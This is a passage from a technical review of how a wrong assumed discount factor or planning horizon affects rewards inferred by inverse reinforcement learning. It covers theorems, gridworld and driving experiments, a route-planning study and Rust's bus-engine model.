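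Combining Theorem 9 with the lemma behind Skalse and Abate's theorem on wrong discount factors gives a partial answer that neither paper states. Suppose two demonstrators, both naïve or both sophisticated, have discount function d, and a Boltzmann learner assumes exponential discounting with factor γ_A and judges the result with the same factor. One demonstrator has a reward of 1 for entering the state in the proof of Theorem 9 and −1/d(1) for leaving it, and the other has the opposite reward. Both behave as if they had no preferences, so the learner cannot tell them apart. If γ_A differs from d(1), the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders under the learner's discounting, so the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

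## How much harm does a wrong horizon do in experiments?

The theorems establish how bad an inferred reward can be when the learner has the wrong discount factor, but not how bad it usually is. Four studies from 2019 to 2022 measured this on small tasks, mostly gridworlds (maps of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time). Most of their demonstrators are computer programs with a known reward and a bias that the experimenters chose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that experimenters use simulated demonstrators because they can't choose a real person's biases and have no independent record of that person's true reward to check the inferred reward against.

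### How the error grows with the gap

Hong and colleagues, whose bound on the reward error covers myopia, also tested a lowered discount factor in three gridworlds. Each is 8 by 4 squares and contains walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a closer waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a direction the agent didn't choose. The demonstrator is noisily optimal, with a discount factor below 0.98. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and is given everything else except the goal's value, for which it considers 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It is also given the demonstrator's exact policy, so there is no sampling noise.

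The lower the demonstrator's discount factor, the more it prefers the waypoint, and the learner infers from this that the goal is worth little. In a rough calculation with the goal ten steps away, a demonstrator with γ = 0.97 gives the goal a weight of 0.74, while the learner assumes 0.82, so a goal worth 3 looks like one worth about 2.7. At γ = 0.9 the weight is 0.35, and the goal looks like one worth about 1.3. Hong and colleagues report the squared error, which in this example would be about 0.09 at γ = 0.97 and about 3 at γ = 0.9.

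In their gridworlds the error grew gradually, and the inferred reward was nearly right whenever the learner's model predicted the behaviour nearly right. But the design leaves little room for a very large error. The true value is 3 and the learner considers only values from 1 to 4, so the squared error can never exceed 4.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, measured how well a planner performs when it optimises an inferred reward. They generated 14-by-14 gridworlds with rewards or penalties on seven squares and inferred a reward from each demonstrator's behaviour. They scored the planner by the true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. One of their learners computes plans exactly over the full horizon and assumes that the demonstrator does the same. It scored 98.1% with an optimal demonstrator, 96.7%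 with a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, 96.1% with a naïve one, and 87.5% with a myopic demonstrator that planned only a few steps ahead. Myopia lowered the score by about 11 percentage points, and hyperbolic discounting lowered it by at most 2.

Shah and colleagues suggest why a wrong assumption can do so little harm in this task. A demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square shows where that square is, and a planner can then go there and stay. But a myopic demonstrator may never approach the best square, because it lies beyond the demonstrator's horizon.

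### Mistaking a short-sighted agent for a noisy one

Chan and colleagues asked whether a demonstrator's bias harms the learner more than a wrong model of that bias does. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99. Three states give rewards, each with four possible values, so there are 64 possible reward functions. The learner watches the demonstrator for up to 30 steps and computes the exact probability of each reward function. Its score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 as equally likely scores 4.16.

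The agents had eight kinds of irrationality, including a lowered discount factor, planning with a fixed number of steps, and a form of hyperbolic discounting. When the learner had the correct model of the agent, irrationality often did no harm. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality even made the true reward easier to identify than perfect rationality did. But when the learner modelled the agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences became far worse, in some cases worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

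A gridworld example shows how an agent's short horizon misleads a Boltzmann learner that assumes the agent looks further ahead. The map is a 5-by-5 sheet of ice with holes that subtract 10 points and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. The agent looks at most four steps ahead, and only one reward is that close to its starting square. It walks to the nearer reward even if the farther one is worth far more, because it never considers the farther one. The learner assumes that the agent compared the two, so it concludes that the nearer reward is not much smaller than the farther one. Watching the agent repeat the trip makes the learner more confident in this conclusion. A learner that knew the horizon would conclude that the agent likes the nearer reward, but would infer nothing about the farther one from the agent's behaviour.

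A short horizon can also be informative if the learner knows about it. On the same map, a rational agent detours around a hole to reach an upper reward of 4, whether the lower reward is 0 or 1. An agent that looks five steps ahead heads for the lower reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so only this agent's choice reveals the value of the lower reward.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task, in which a car must merge between two slower ones. The driver plans three, five or seven time steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The learner knows the horizon and must work out which of four weights the driver gives to keeping its target speed. A learner that ignored the driver's behaviour would have a log loss of 1.386.

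| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from optimising the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of seven steps, all four weights led to similar driving, so the learner inferred almost nothing from it. With three or five steps, drivers with enough weight on speed left the road to overtake. The results in the last two columns are probably too favorable, because they come from a different inference method that started its search from the true weights. In those columns, the best possible return is 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. Assuming Boltzmann rationality did great harm in this task too.

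Two features of these experiments make a wrong horizon look more harmful than it may be for a planner. First, log loss ignores how similar the wrong rewards are to the true one. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, even if it favours a reward that is almost the same. Second, β = 10 is a strong assumption because it treats choices as nearly free of noise. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that a choice worse than the best by Δ under the true reward has a likelihood of at most exp(−βΔ) under that reward. For Δ = 1, this limit is 0.37 if β = 1 but only 0.00005 if β = 10. Part of the damage that Chan and colleagues found may therefore come from assuming too little noise rather than from the wrong horizon itself.

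A learner with an approximate model of the agent's bias often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true when the learner assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree. It was also true when the learner confused two kinds of myopia, assuming a lowered discount factor for an agent that planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

### Compensating for an unknown horizon

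A learner can treat the effects of myopia as noise and estimate how noisy the person is, instead of modelling the myopia itself. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 10-by-10 gridworlds whose squares come in four colours. The reward function gives each colour a value, and the learner considers 1,000 candidates, each a four-number vector of length 1. In a calibration phase, the simulated person gives feedback five times on each of four known reward functions, and the learner picks the β that best explains the feedback. It then uses this β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

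Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β does no harm doesn't apply here. The candidates all have the same length, so the learner can't make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, and it has only five observations instead of unlimited data.

The simulated person had a lowered discount factor and otherwise behaved like a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1. How much a fitted β helped, compared with simply assuming β = 1, depended on the kind of feedback:

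- With demonstrations, it reduced the regret, meaning the true reward lost by optimising the inferred one. Often a large gap remained between this learner and one that knew the exact bias.
- With comparisons, where the person says which of two paths is better, it helped substantially, but only over a limited range of discount factors. Outside that range, even the learner that knew the exact bias could not recover the reward well.
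- With emergency stops, where the person chooses the point at which a robot should halt, the improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

The clearest figures come from demonstrators with a discount factor of 0.5 that also gave too much weight to extreme rewards. On a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model of both biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be noise.

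Fitting β makes the learner give the behaviour less weight, but it cannot recover information that the behaviour lacks. When the discount factor was 0.1, a Boltzmann model could imitate the myopic demonstrator closely, but nearly all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well because the demonstrator ignored almost everything beyond its next step.

Shah and colleagues tried a more ambitious remedy by learning how the demonstrator plans. They used a value iteration network, a neural network structured like a planning algorithm. One version first trains on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others. Another version is given no rewards. It starts by imitating an optimal planner, then adjusts its planning and its reward estimates together. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to plan like an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and kept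 it fixed. The figures are again percentages of the maximum reward, and the noisy demonstrators add Boltzmann noise to the same biases.

| Demonstrator | Assumes optimality | Assumes Boltzmann | Learns planning from known rewards | Learns planning without known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Myopic, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Naïve | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
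| Naïve, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |

Learning from known rewards helped a great deal with noisy hyperbolic discounters and somewhat with noisy myopic ones, but not with the noise-free myopic demonstrator. The network also planned poorly. With an optimal demonstrator, replacing the exact planner with a network that had learned from known rewards reduced the score from 98.1% to 86.9%. This loss was slightly larger than the exact planner's loss from assuming the wrong horizon for the myopic demonstrator. For the noise-free myopic demonstrator, the exact planner with the wrong horizon scored higher (87.5%) than both networks meant to learn the right one.

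A later rerun of this benchmark indicates that the earlier method was at fault. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from policies. With 5,000 pairs of policies and known rewards, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of demonstrator, including the myopic and hyperbolic ones. The behaviour of these agents therefore contained enough information to plan well. But the network has to be trained on examples with known rewards, and the new behaviour must come from the same kind of demonstrator as those examples. Such examples are easy to generate in a simulation. With people, an experimenter can assign goals in a laboratory, but must then assume that people plan in the same way when they pursue their own goals.

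Predicting a demonstrator's actions more accurately does not guarantee more useful inferred rewards, which matters for any study that has no true rewards to check against. One of Shah and colleagues' less successful variants learned planning and rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. On new maps, it predicted 62.8% of the myopic demonstrator's actions, compared with 56.1% for the version that did start from one. But a planner using its inferred rewards collected only 2.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 82.6% for the other version.

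### Tests with people

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a single policy to imitate all ten players. The learner inferred the pad's horizontal position, modeling the players as a mixture of a near-optimal policy and the imitation policy. As the imitation policy's share rose, the error in the inferred position fell.

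This is evidence that better models of people lead to better rewards, but it is little evidence about discounting, because nobody estimated the players' discount factors or varied the one that the learner assumed. The players' visible problem was with gravity, since they tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The simulated players in this game had other biases too, such as a wrong idea of the engine's power or too little training. Mixing in the true human policy is an unusually favourable way to improve a model, because the mixture is guaranteed to end at the right answer. A researcher who adjusts γ in a model that is wrong in other respects has no such guarantee.

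The user study by Ghosal and colleagues has a similar limitation. Seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitting β improved the inferences from demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The errors came from the controls, so the study doesn't show whether fitting β would compensate for impatience.

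*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test, which analysed 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. It compared a standard IRL method, which assumes planning over the full horizon, with one that lets the planning depth vary from moment to moment. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers.

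On held-out episodes, flexible depth raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 54.9% to 64.7% for pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for drivers. A single fixed depth reached 61.0% for pedestrians and 65.4% for drivers. So a limited horizon describes these people better than a full one.

The inferred rewards changed much less. The correlation between the rewards from the two methods was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeating the same method with a different random start gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. Changing the assumed horizon thus altered the drivers' rewards no more than changing the random start did, and the pedestrians' rewards only slightly more.

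This is moderately reassuring, but nobody knows these people's true rewards, and both methods could make the same error. The methods also differ in more than the horizon. The flexible one combines several policies and adds an estimate of everything beyond the planning depth, so its agents still take the distant future into account. Shah and colleagues' results show that better prediction does not establish that a reward is right. Simple imitation, which infers no reward, predicted both groups better than either method.

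No larger study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the assumed discount factor and check the result against a known reward. *MAVRL* (2026), which combines several kinds of feedback, tests wrong assumptions about how noisy people are and how readily they stop a robot, but not about their horizon. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies ordinary IRL to simulated drivers with limited attention, but it estimates the discount rate along with the reward instead of assuming one.

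### Why the results look milder than the theory

Skalse and Abate's theorem allows any reward function, and its criterion for the result is the ranking of all policies. The experiments restrict the reward functions and use a different criterion.

| Study | What the learner has to infer | Main measures of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | One number | Squared distance |
| Chan and colleagues | One of at most 64 reward functions in the random problems | Log loss |
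| Ghosal and colleagues | Four colour values with a fixed total length | Regret of the best policy |
| Shah and colleagues | One number per square | Reward collected by an optimal planner |
| Kim and colleagues | A neural network's reward for each state and action | Prediction, and agreement between methods |

The theorem's counterexamples use huge rewards that nearly cancel. A learner can't return such rewards if it chooses between goal values from 1 to 4, or between colour values of fixed length. Shah and colleagues set no limit on the size of rewards, but their rewards depend only on the square. Their agents can always stay put or move to a neighbouring square, which links the states as Cao and colleagues require. Under these conditions, the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in γ if movement is reliable and the behaviour is noisy.

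The gaps in the experiments are far larger than those in the theory. Ghosal and colleagues used discount factors as low as 0.1, and Chan and colleagues' agents planned as little as one step ahead, whereas the theorem already applies to a gap of 0.0001. The experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem. They show that when the candidate rewards are few or simple, even a badly wrong horizon may reduce a planner's reward by only a tenth, although the learner can become confident of the wrong answer.

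The choice of planner also reduces the harm. Shah and colleagues optimised the inferred reward over the same full horizon that their rational learner had assumed, which corresponds to γ_E = γ_A. In that case the theorem's failures arise only when the demonstrator's own rewards are large and almost cancel, which will rarely happen with randomly placed rewards on seven squares. None of the four older studies inferred a reward with one horizon and then gave it to a planner with another.

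No study measured whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. The regret and percentage scores test only the policy that is best under the inferred reward. In the driving task with a horizon of seven steps, the inferred weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.350 to the true ones, yet optimising them achieved 86% of the possible improvement over driving straight ahead. The correlations that Kim and colleagues report come closer to comparing rankings, since they are unaffected by the scale of the reward or any constant added to it. But unlike the STARC distance, they change under potential shaping. STARC appeared in 2023, after the four older studies, but would be straightforward to apply to their gridworlds because the true rewards and transitions are known.

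## Why can assuming too short a horizon give better results?

IRL sometimes learns a better policy with a discount factor that is too low than with the correct one. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) ran IRL algorithms on a limited number of expert demonstrations, using a discount factor lower than the expert's. The resulting policies often matched the expert's in more states than policies learned with the true discount factor.

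The idea comes from ordinary planning, where the planner knows the reward but has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that such a planner can find a better policy with a horizon shorter than the true one. With a long horizon, small errors in the estimated transitions build up over many steps, and the planner may pick a policy that looks good only in its faulty model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes experiments in which intermediate discount factors worked best, and the best discount factor rose as the model became more accurate. Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IRL, where the learner knows the transitions but not the reward.

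### The bound

Suppose the expert always acts optimally, with discount factor γ_D and rewards between 0 and R_max. The learner observes N of the expert's choices, each a state and the action taken there. It assumes a lower discount factor γ_A, infers a reward, and finds the best policy for that reward under γ_A. Xu and colleagues then score this policy by the expert's true reward and γ_D. The loss is the largest shortfall from the expert's own policy over all starting states. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

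loss ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ_A)²] · √( log(|S|·|Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + R_max · (γ_D − γ_A) / ((1 − γ_D)(1 − γ_A))

Here |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal under γ_A.

The first term represents the error from limited data, which decreases with N and increases with γ_A. The second represents the error from planning over too short a horizon, which falls to zero as γ_A approaches γ_D. Their sum can therefore be smallest at some γ_A below γ_D.

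The second term is R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. For γ_D = 0.99 and γ_A = 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so the term is 90 R_max. No policy can earn more than 100 R_max, so this term alone makes the bound almost uninformative. For the first term, take 100 states, 100 observations and 95% confidence, and suppose, unrealistically, that only one policy is possible. The term is then about 37 R_max at γ_A = 0.9 and about 3,700 R_max at γ_A = 0.99. The sum of the two terms stays above 99 R_max whichever γ_A the learner picks. The bound gives a reason to expect a U-shaped error curve, but it doesn't show which γ_A minimizes the error or how much the learner gains by using it.

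The second term also measures the wrong loss. It measures the loss from planning with the expert's true reward over a shorter horizon, but the learner fits its reward to the horizon it assumes. In the choice between 5 now and 10 after five steps, a planner that assumed a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 still behaved like the demonstrator, because the inferred reward made up for the shorter horizon. The second term is still 5 R_max in that case.

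The proof of the first term has gaps. Xu and colleagues estimate the expert's policy by copying its action in every observed state and leaving the other states blank. They then bound an error that is positive only where the estimate contains an action the expert would not take. Since the expert always takes the same action in a given state, this error is always zero. The calculation therefore omits the learner's mistakes in unobserved states, which are the ones that matter for overfitting. The appendix also derives a threshold that grows with √N, while the one in the theorem shrinks with √N. Finally, the proof assumes that a different choice of V can fully compensate for the change from γ_D to γ_A, which is generally impossible. The bound is better treated as a sketch of a plausible trade-off than as an established guarantee.

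It is also unclear whether a long horizon must make IRL so much less accurate. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier bounds on IRL's error in imitating an expert grow with the square of the horizon. The paper's own bounds for maximum-entropy IRL can be independent of the horizon in favourable settings.

### Does a longer horizon allow more policies?

Xu and colleagues attribute the first term to the number of policies the learner has to choose between. If more policies are possible, more of them will fit a small sample by luck. They count a policy as possible if it is optimal for at least one reward that gives each state exactly one action with the highest immediate reward.

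They prove that raising γ_A never removes a possible policy, and that only one policy is possible at γ_A = 0. They also prove that, in an environment built for the proof, at least (|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) · |S| policies are possible as γ_A approaches 1. With nine actions and 100 states, that is more than 10⁹¹ of about 10⁹⁵ total policies.

The second claim requires more than the stated restriction. For any policy, a reward of 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for every other action belongs to the class, since one action is strictly best in each state. The policy collects 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it is optimal for every discount factor, including zero. All 10⁹⁵ policies are therefore possible at every γ_A. The count of one at γ_A = 0 is correct only if the immediately best action in each state is the same for all rewards in the class, and a learner would then have to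 know that action in advance.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They introduce the restriction because any policy can be optimal if rewards are arbitrary. The planning version of the argument doesn't need this restriction, because Jiang and colleagues hold the reward fixed and vary the transitions when they count policies. A planner that looks only at immediate rewards then has just one policy to choose, apart from ties. In IRL the reward is unknown, and a different choice of reward can make up for a short horizon.

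Even if the number of policies is the same for every γ_A, the first term increases with γ_A because of the factor 1/(1 − γ_A)². That factor reflects a simpler reason why short horizons might help. Suppose the learner wrongly infers a reward for a square nine steps away. The planner gives that reward 91% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.99, 39% at 0.9 and 0.2% at 0.5. A mistake about one square can therefore affect choices all over the map when the horizon is long, but only nearby choices when it is short.

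### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four kinds of task, with ten random environments of each kind. Two are gridworlds, of 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 squares, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at any of four or six goals. The other two are objectworlds, where the reward depends on the colours of objects scattered over the map. The agent has nine actions in every state and moves at random 10% of the time.

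One algorithm was a version of Ng and Russell's linear programming method, and its expert had a discount factor of 0.99. The other was maximum-entropy IRL without discounting, where the assumed horizon was a fixed number of steps and the true horizon was 20 steps. The error was the number of states where the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. It included states absent from the demonstrations, so it tested generalisation within an environment.

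With few demonstrations, the error curves were generally U-shaped. The error fell as the assumed horizon increased, was lowest at a horizon shorter than the true one, and then rose sharply. With plentiful demonstrations, the linear programming method made few errors even at very low discount factors, because it could match the expert step by step. Maximum-entropy IRL still did badly with very short horizons because its reward had to be a weighted sum of a state's features, and such a reward cannot reproduce every pattern of actions.

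As the amount of data increased, the best discount factor started high, dropped sharply, and then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with very little data needs a long horizon to extrapolate from the few states it has seen. This is plausible, but the bound does not predict the drop. More data shrinks only the bound's first term, so the best γ_A according to the bound can only rise.

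Cross-validation can find a good discount factor when the true one is unknown. Xu and colleagues drew 20 candidates at random between 0 and 0.99, trained with each on 80% of the demonstrations, and kept the one with the fewest errors on the other 20%. They compared this method with an "oracle" that trained on all the demonstrations and chose its discount factor by checking every state against the expert. The two made almost the same number of errors on all four tasks, and cross-validation made clearly fewer than a learner using the true value. Choosing the horizon for maximum-entropy IRL in the same way gave similar results.

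Some features of the experimental design favour short horizons. The gridworld goals are all worth the same, and the expert heads for the nearest one. If moves were reliable, that would be the best policy at any discount factor above zero, so these tasks hardly test planning for distant rewards. The candidate discount factors could not exceed 0.99, and on average fewer than two of the 20 were above 0.9, so cross-validation barely explored horizons between 10 and 100 steps.

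The way the data were generated and used may also have contributed to the rise in error at long horizons. The linear programming method treats each unobserved state as if the journey ended there, and the inferred reward depends more on this false assumption as the assumed horizon gets longer. For maximum-entropy IRL, Xu and colleagues generated new demonstrations for each horizon, making each demonstration as long as the horizon and keeping the total number of observed states constant. With 100 observations, a horizon of 5 therefore came with 20 different starting points, and a horizon of 20 with only five. Shortening the horizon would not add starting points to a fixed set of demonstrations.

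The error count also treats all wrong actions alike, so taking a route nearly as good as the expert's counts as much as walking away from the goal. The experiments are good evidence that a shorter horizon can improve agreement with an expert in small environments, but they don't show how much this improvement affects reward.

### Receding horizons in practice

Engineers have mostly shortened horizons to save computation. In receding-horizon methods, the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, takes the first step, and plans again. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) tested this on simulated control tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot whose task lasts 1,000 steps. The expert scored about 3,220. Learning with a horizon of 5 steps quickly reached 1,100 and then stopped improving. A horizon of 20 scored 3,072 and a horizon of 100 scored 3,083,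 so the shorter horizon did not improve the result, but it needed less than a tenth as much simulated experience to pass 3,000.

The largest test comes from route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred the preferences of drivers and of people on mopeds and scooters from 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. They measured how often the best route under the inferred reward exactly matched the route the traveller took.

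Their method assumes that a traveller chooses noisily for the next H steps and then follows the best route to the destination. With H = 1 it becomes the Boltzmann-rational model, and with unlimited H the maximum-entropy model. With H = 0 there is no noise at all. The table gives the match rates in nine test cities, all with the most flexible type of reward:

| Model of the traveller | Noisy steps, H | Car trips matched | Two-wheeler trips matched |
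|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Receding horizon | best of 2, 10 and 100 | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy | unlimited | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Barnes and colleagues got the best routes with a horizon of 10, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy model. The average car trip has about 100 road segments, and travellers in their model still look ahead to the destination, because the method counts the cost of every segment in full, without discounting. They contrast it with an older method that ignores all reward beyond the horizon. Their result concerns how to model noise in later choices, so it is only weak evidence that travellers are short-sighted or discount later costs.

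The receding horizon also improved accuracy very little, beating the next-best model by 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call these gains statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The form of the reward mattered much more. For the maximum-entropy model, replacing a simple weighted sum of road features with the most flexible reward raised the match rate for cars by almost five points. Worldwide, the finished system matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for hand-tuned penalties, and the choice of horizon accounts for little of that improvement.

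Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the advantage of a medium horizon, because the data cover 110 million trips. Barnes and colleagues suggest instead that people consider many routes over the next stretch and use a rough approximation beyond it. If so, the shorter horizon helps because it is closer to how people plan.

The same may be true of the pedestrians and drivers in a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, where limiting the planning depth improved predictions of their actions. When a single depth was used for every situation, 5 steps fitted the pedestrians best and 12 steps fitted the drivers best. Twelve was the smallest depth tried for drivers, so a shorter one might have fitted better. As in the route study, reward beyond the horizon still counts. The estimated depths are also somewhat unstable. Estimates of how much each driver's depth changes when another car is close ahead agreed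 only weakly between training runs.

### Matching actions and recovering the reward

These findings are consistent with the theorem that any error in the discount factor removes the guarantee on the inferred reward. Xu and colleagues always use the inferred reward with the discount factor that produced it and judge only the resulting actions, whereas Skalse and Abate judge the reward itself by how it ranks all policies.

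A learner can make no errors on the first test and still get the worst possible result on the second. In the three-state example, planning with rewards of −96 and 102 at the learner's discount factor of 0.96 reproduces the demonstrator's choice, so the error count would be zero. But at the demonstrator's discount factor of 0.95, the same rewards rank all policies in the wrong order.

Planning with the same discount factor used to infer the reward protects the imitation only while the environment stays the same. An optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9, choosing between 5 now and 10 later, waits whether the delay is five steps or six. A learner that assumes 0.8 might infer a later reward of 16, so its planner would wait five steps but not six.

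None of the studies of short horizons tests whether the learned reward still works when the horizon changes. Xu and colleagues report only policies planned with the assumed discount factor, although they could also have planned with 0.99 using the rewards learned with a low one. Xu, Gao and Hsu tested one change of environment. They learned a reward from a noise-free robot, then used it to train a policy for a noisy one. In the hopping task, that policy earned 67% of the expert's noise-free score at the highest noise level, better than the other methods they tested. They leave open whether the reward would work with a different planner, and warn that planning over short stretches may tie the reward to the planner used to learn it.

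The route study shows how a reward can improve predictions without describing a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The algorithm corrected for this by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. The correction improves the predicted routes, but it doesn't mean that drivers enjoy passing the gate, and someone who didn't know about the map error could misread the reward that way. A wrong horizon requires similar corrections, but they are spread over the whole reward function and therefore harder to spot.

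Choosing the horizon by cross-validation is sensible for imitation, provided that the learned reward is used with that same horizon and the environment does not change much. The chosen value is not a reliable estimate of the expert's patience. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the best discount factor fell and then rose as the amount of data grew, although the expert's was always 0.99. Treating the discount factor as unknown also makes the reward harder to identify because more reward functions then fit the same behaviour, as Yao, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*.

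## Can the discount factor be learned from the same behaviour?

If the reward can be any function, no amount of behaviour reveals the discount factor. For every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some reward reproduces the observed policy exactly. In the three-state example, suppose the learner knows that the direct route gives 1 and that leaving s₁ gives 2. The agent takes the detour 71% of the time, which means that the detour is worth 1.9. The reward for entering s₁ must then be 1.9 − 2γ:

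| Assumed γ | Reward for entering s₁ | Predicted share of detours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.95 (true) | 0 | 71% |
| 0.99 | −0.08 | 71% |

The likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed actions, is therefore the same in every row, so a learner cannot find γ by maximising it.

In general, the discount factor can't be learned from the same behaviour, because the reward log π fits that behaviour under every discount factor. Setting the reward of a reference action to zero doesn't change this. For any γ below 1, the observed policy then determines the value function V and, through it, the reward of every other action, so exactly one reward function fits perfectly for each γ.

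Counting the unknowns also shows that the policy alone cannot determine both the rewards and the discount factor γ. With 10 states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers. Fixing the reference action's rewards leaves 20 of the 30 rewards unknown, so adding γ makes 21 unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also counts the transition probabilities among the unknowns. An observer can estimate these from the recorded transitions, but must then assume that the agent's beliefs about them are correct.

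Economists met this problem first, in dynamic discrete choice models. The standard references are a 1994 lemma by John Rust and a 2002 proposition by Magnac and Thesmar. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that the unrestricted model can fit any choices, so a good fit is no evidence for the assumed γ. Applied researchers usually fix γ at a plausible value such as 0.95, or choose a functional form for the reward that happens to make γ estimable.

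### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, fitted such a model to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher either kept a bus running or replaced its engine. Replacement has a fixed cost and resets the engine's mileage to zero, while the cost of running the bus rises with mileage. Rust assumed that it rises in a straight line and estimated both costs from 8,156 monthly observations, once with γ = 0.9999 and once with γ = 0. The costs below are in the model's own units:

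| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing the engine | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | 0.0026 | 0.070 |
| Log-likelihood | −6,055.3 | −6,061.6 |

The two fits are close, but the inferred running costs differ by a factor of 27. A patient manager replaces an engine to save money for years, so a small monthly saving can justify the replacement, whereas a manager with γ = 0 would replace it only if the saving in the current month covered the price.

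Replacing an engine in the newer buses cost $9,499 on average, so the estimates for those buses can be converted to dollars. On that scale, monthly running cost rises by about $4 per 5,000 miles under γ = 0.9999 and by about $126 under γ = 0. After 300,000 miles, a bus would cost about $230 a month more to run than one with a new engine under γ = 0.9999, and about $7,500 a month more under γ = 0.

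The log-likelihood gap of 6.4 is large enough to reject γ = 0, with a p-value of about 0.0004. The 0.0035 in the original table appears to be a misprint. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found a small error in how the original program coded mileage after a replacement. Correcting it barely changed the test result.

But the rejection depends on the assumed shape of the cost curve. Rust also fitted more flexible curves, with these log-likelihoods for the replacement decisions alone:

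| Running cost as a function of mileage | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −300.3 | −306.6 | 6.4 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 | 3.4 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 | 1.4 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 | −0.1 |
| Any function | −261.6 | −261.6 | 0 |

The myopic model fits very slightly better than the other model when the curve is cubic, but the two fits are identical when the curve is unrestricted, as they must be in theory.

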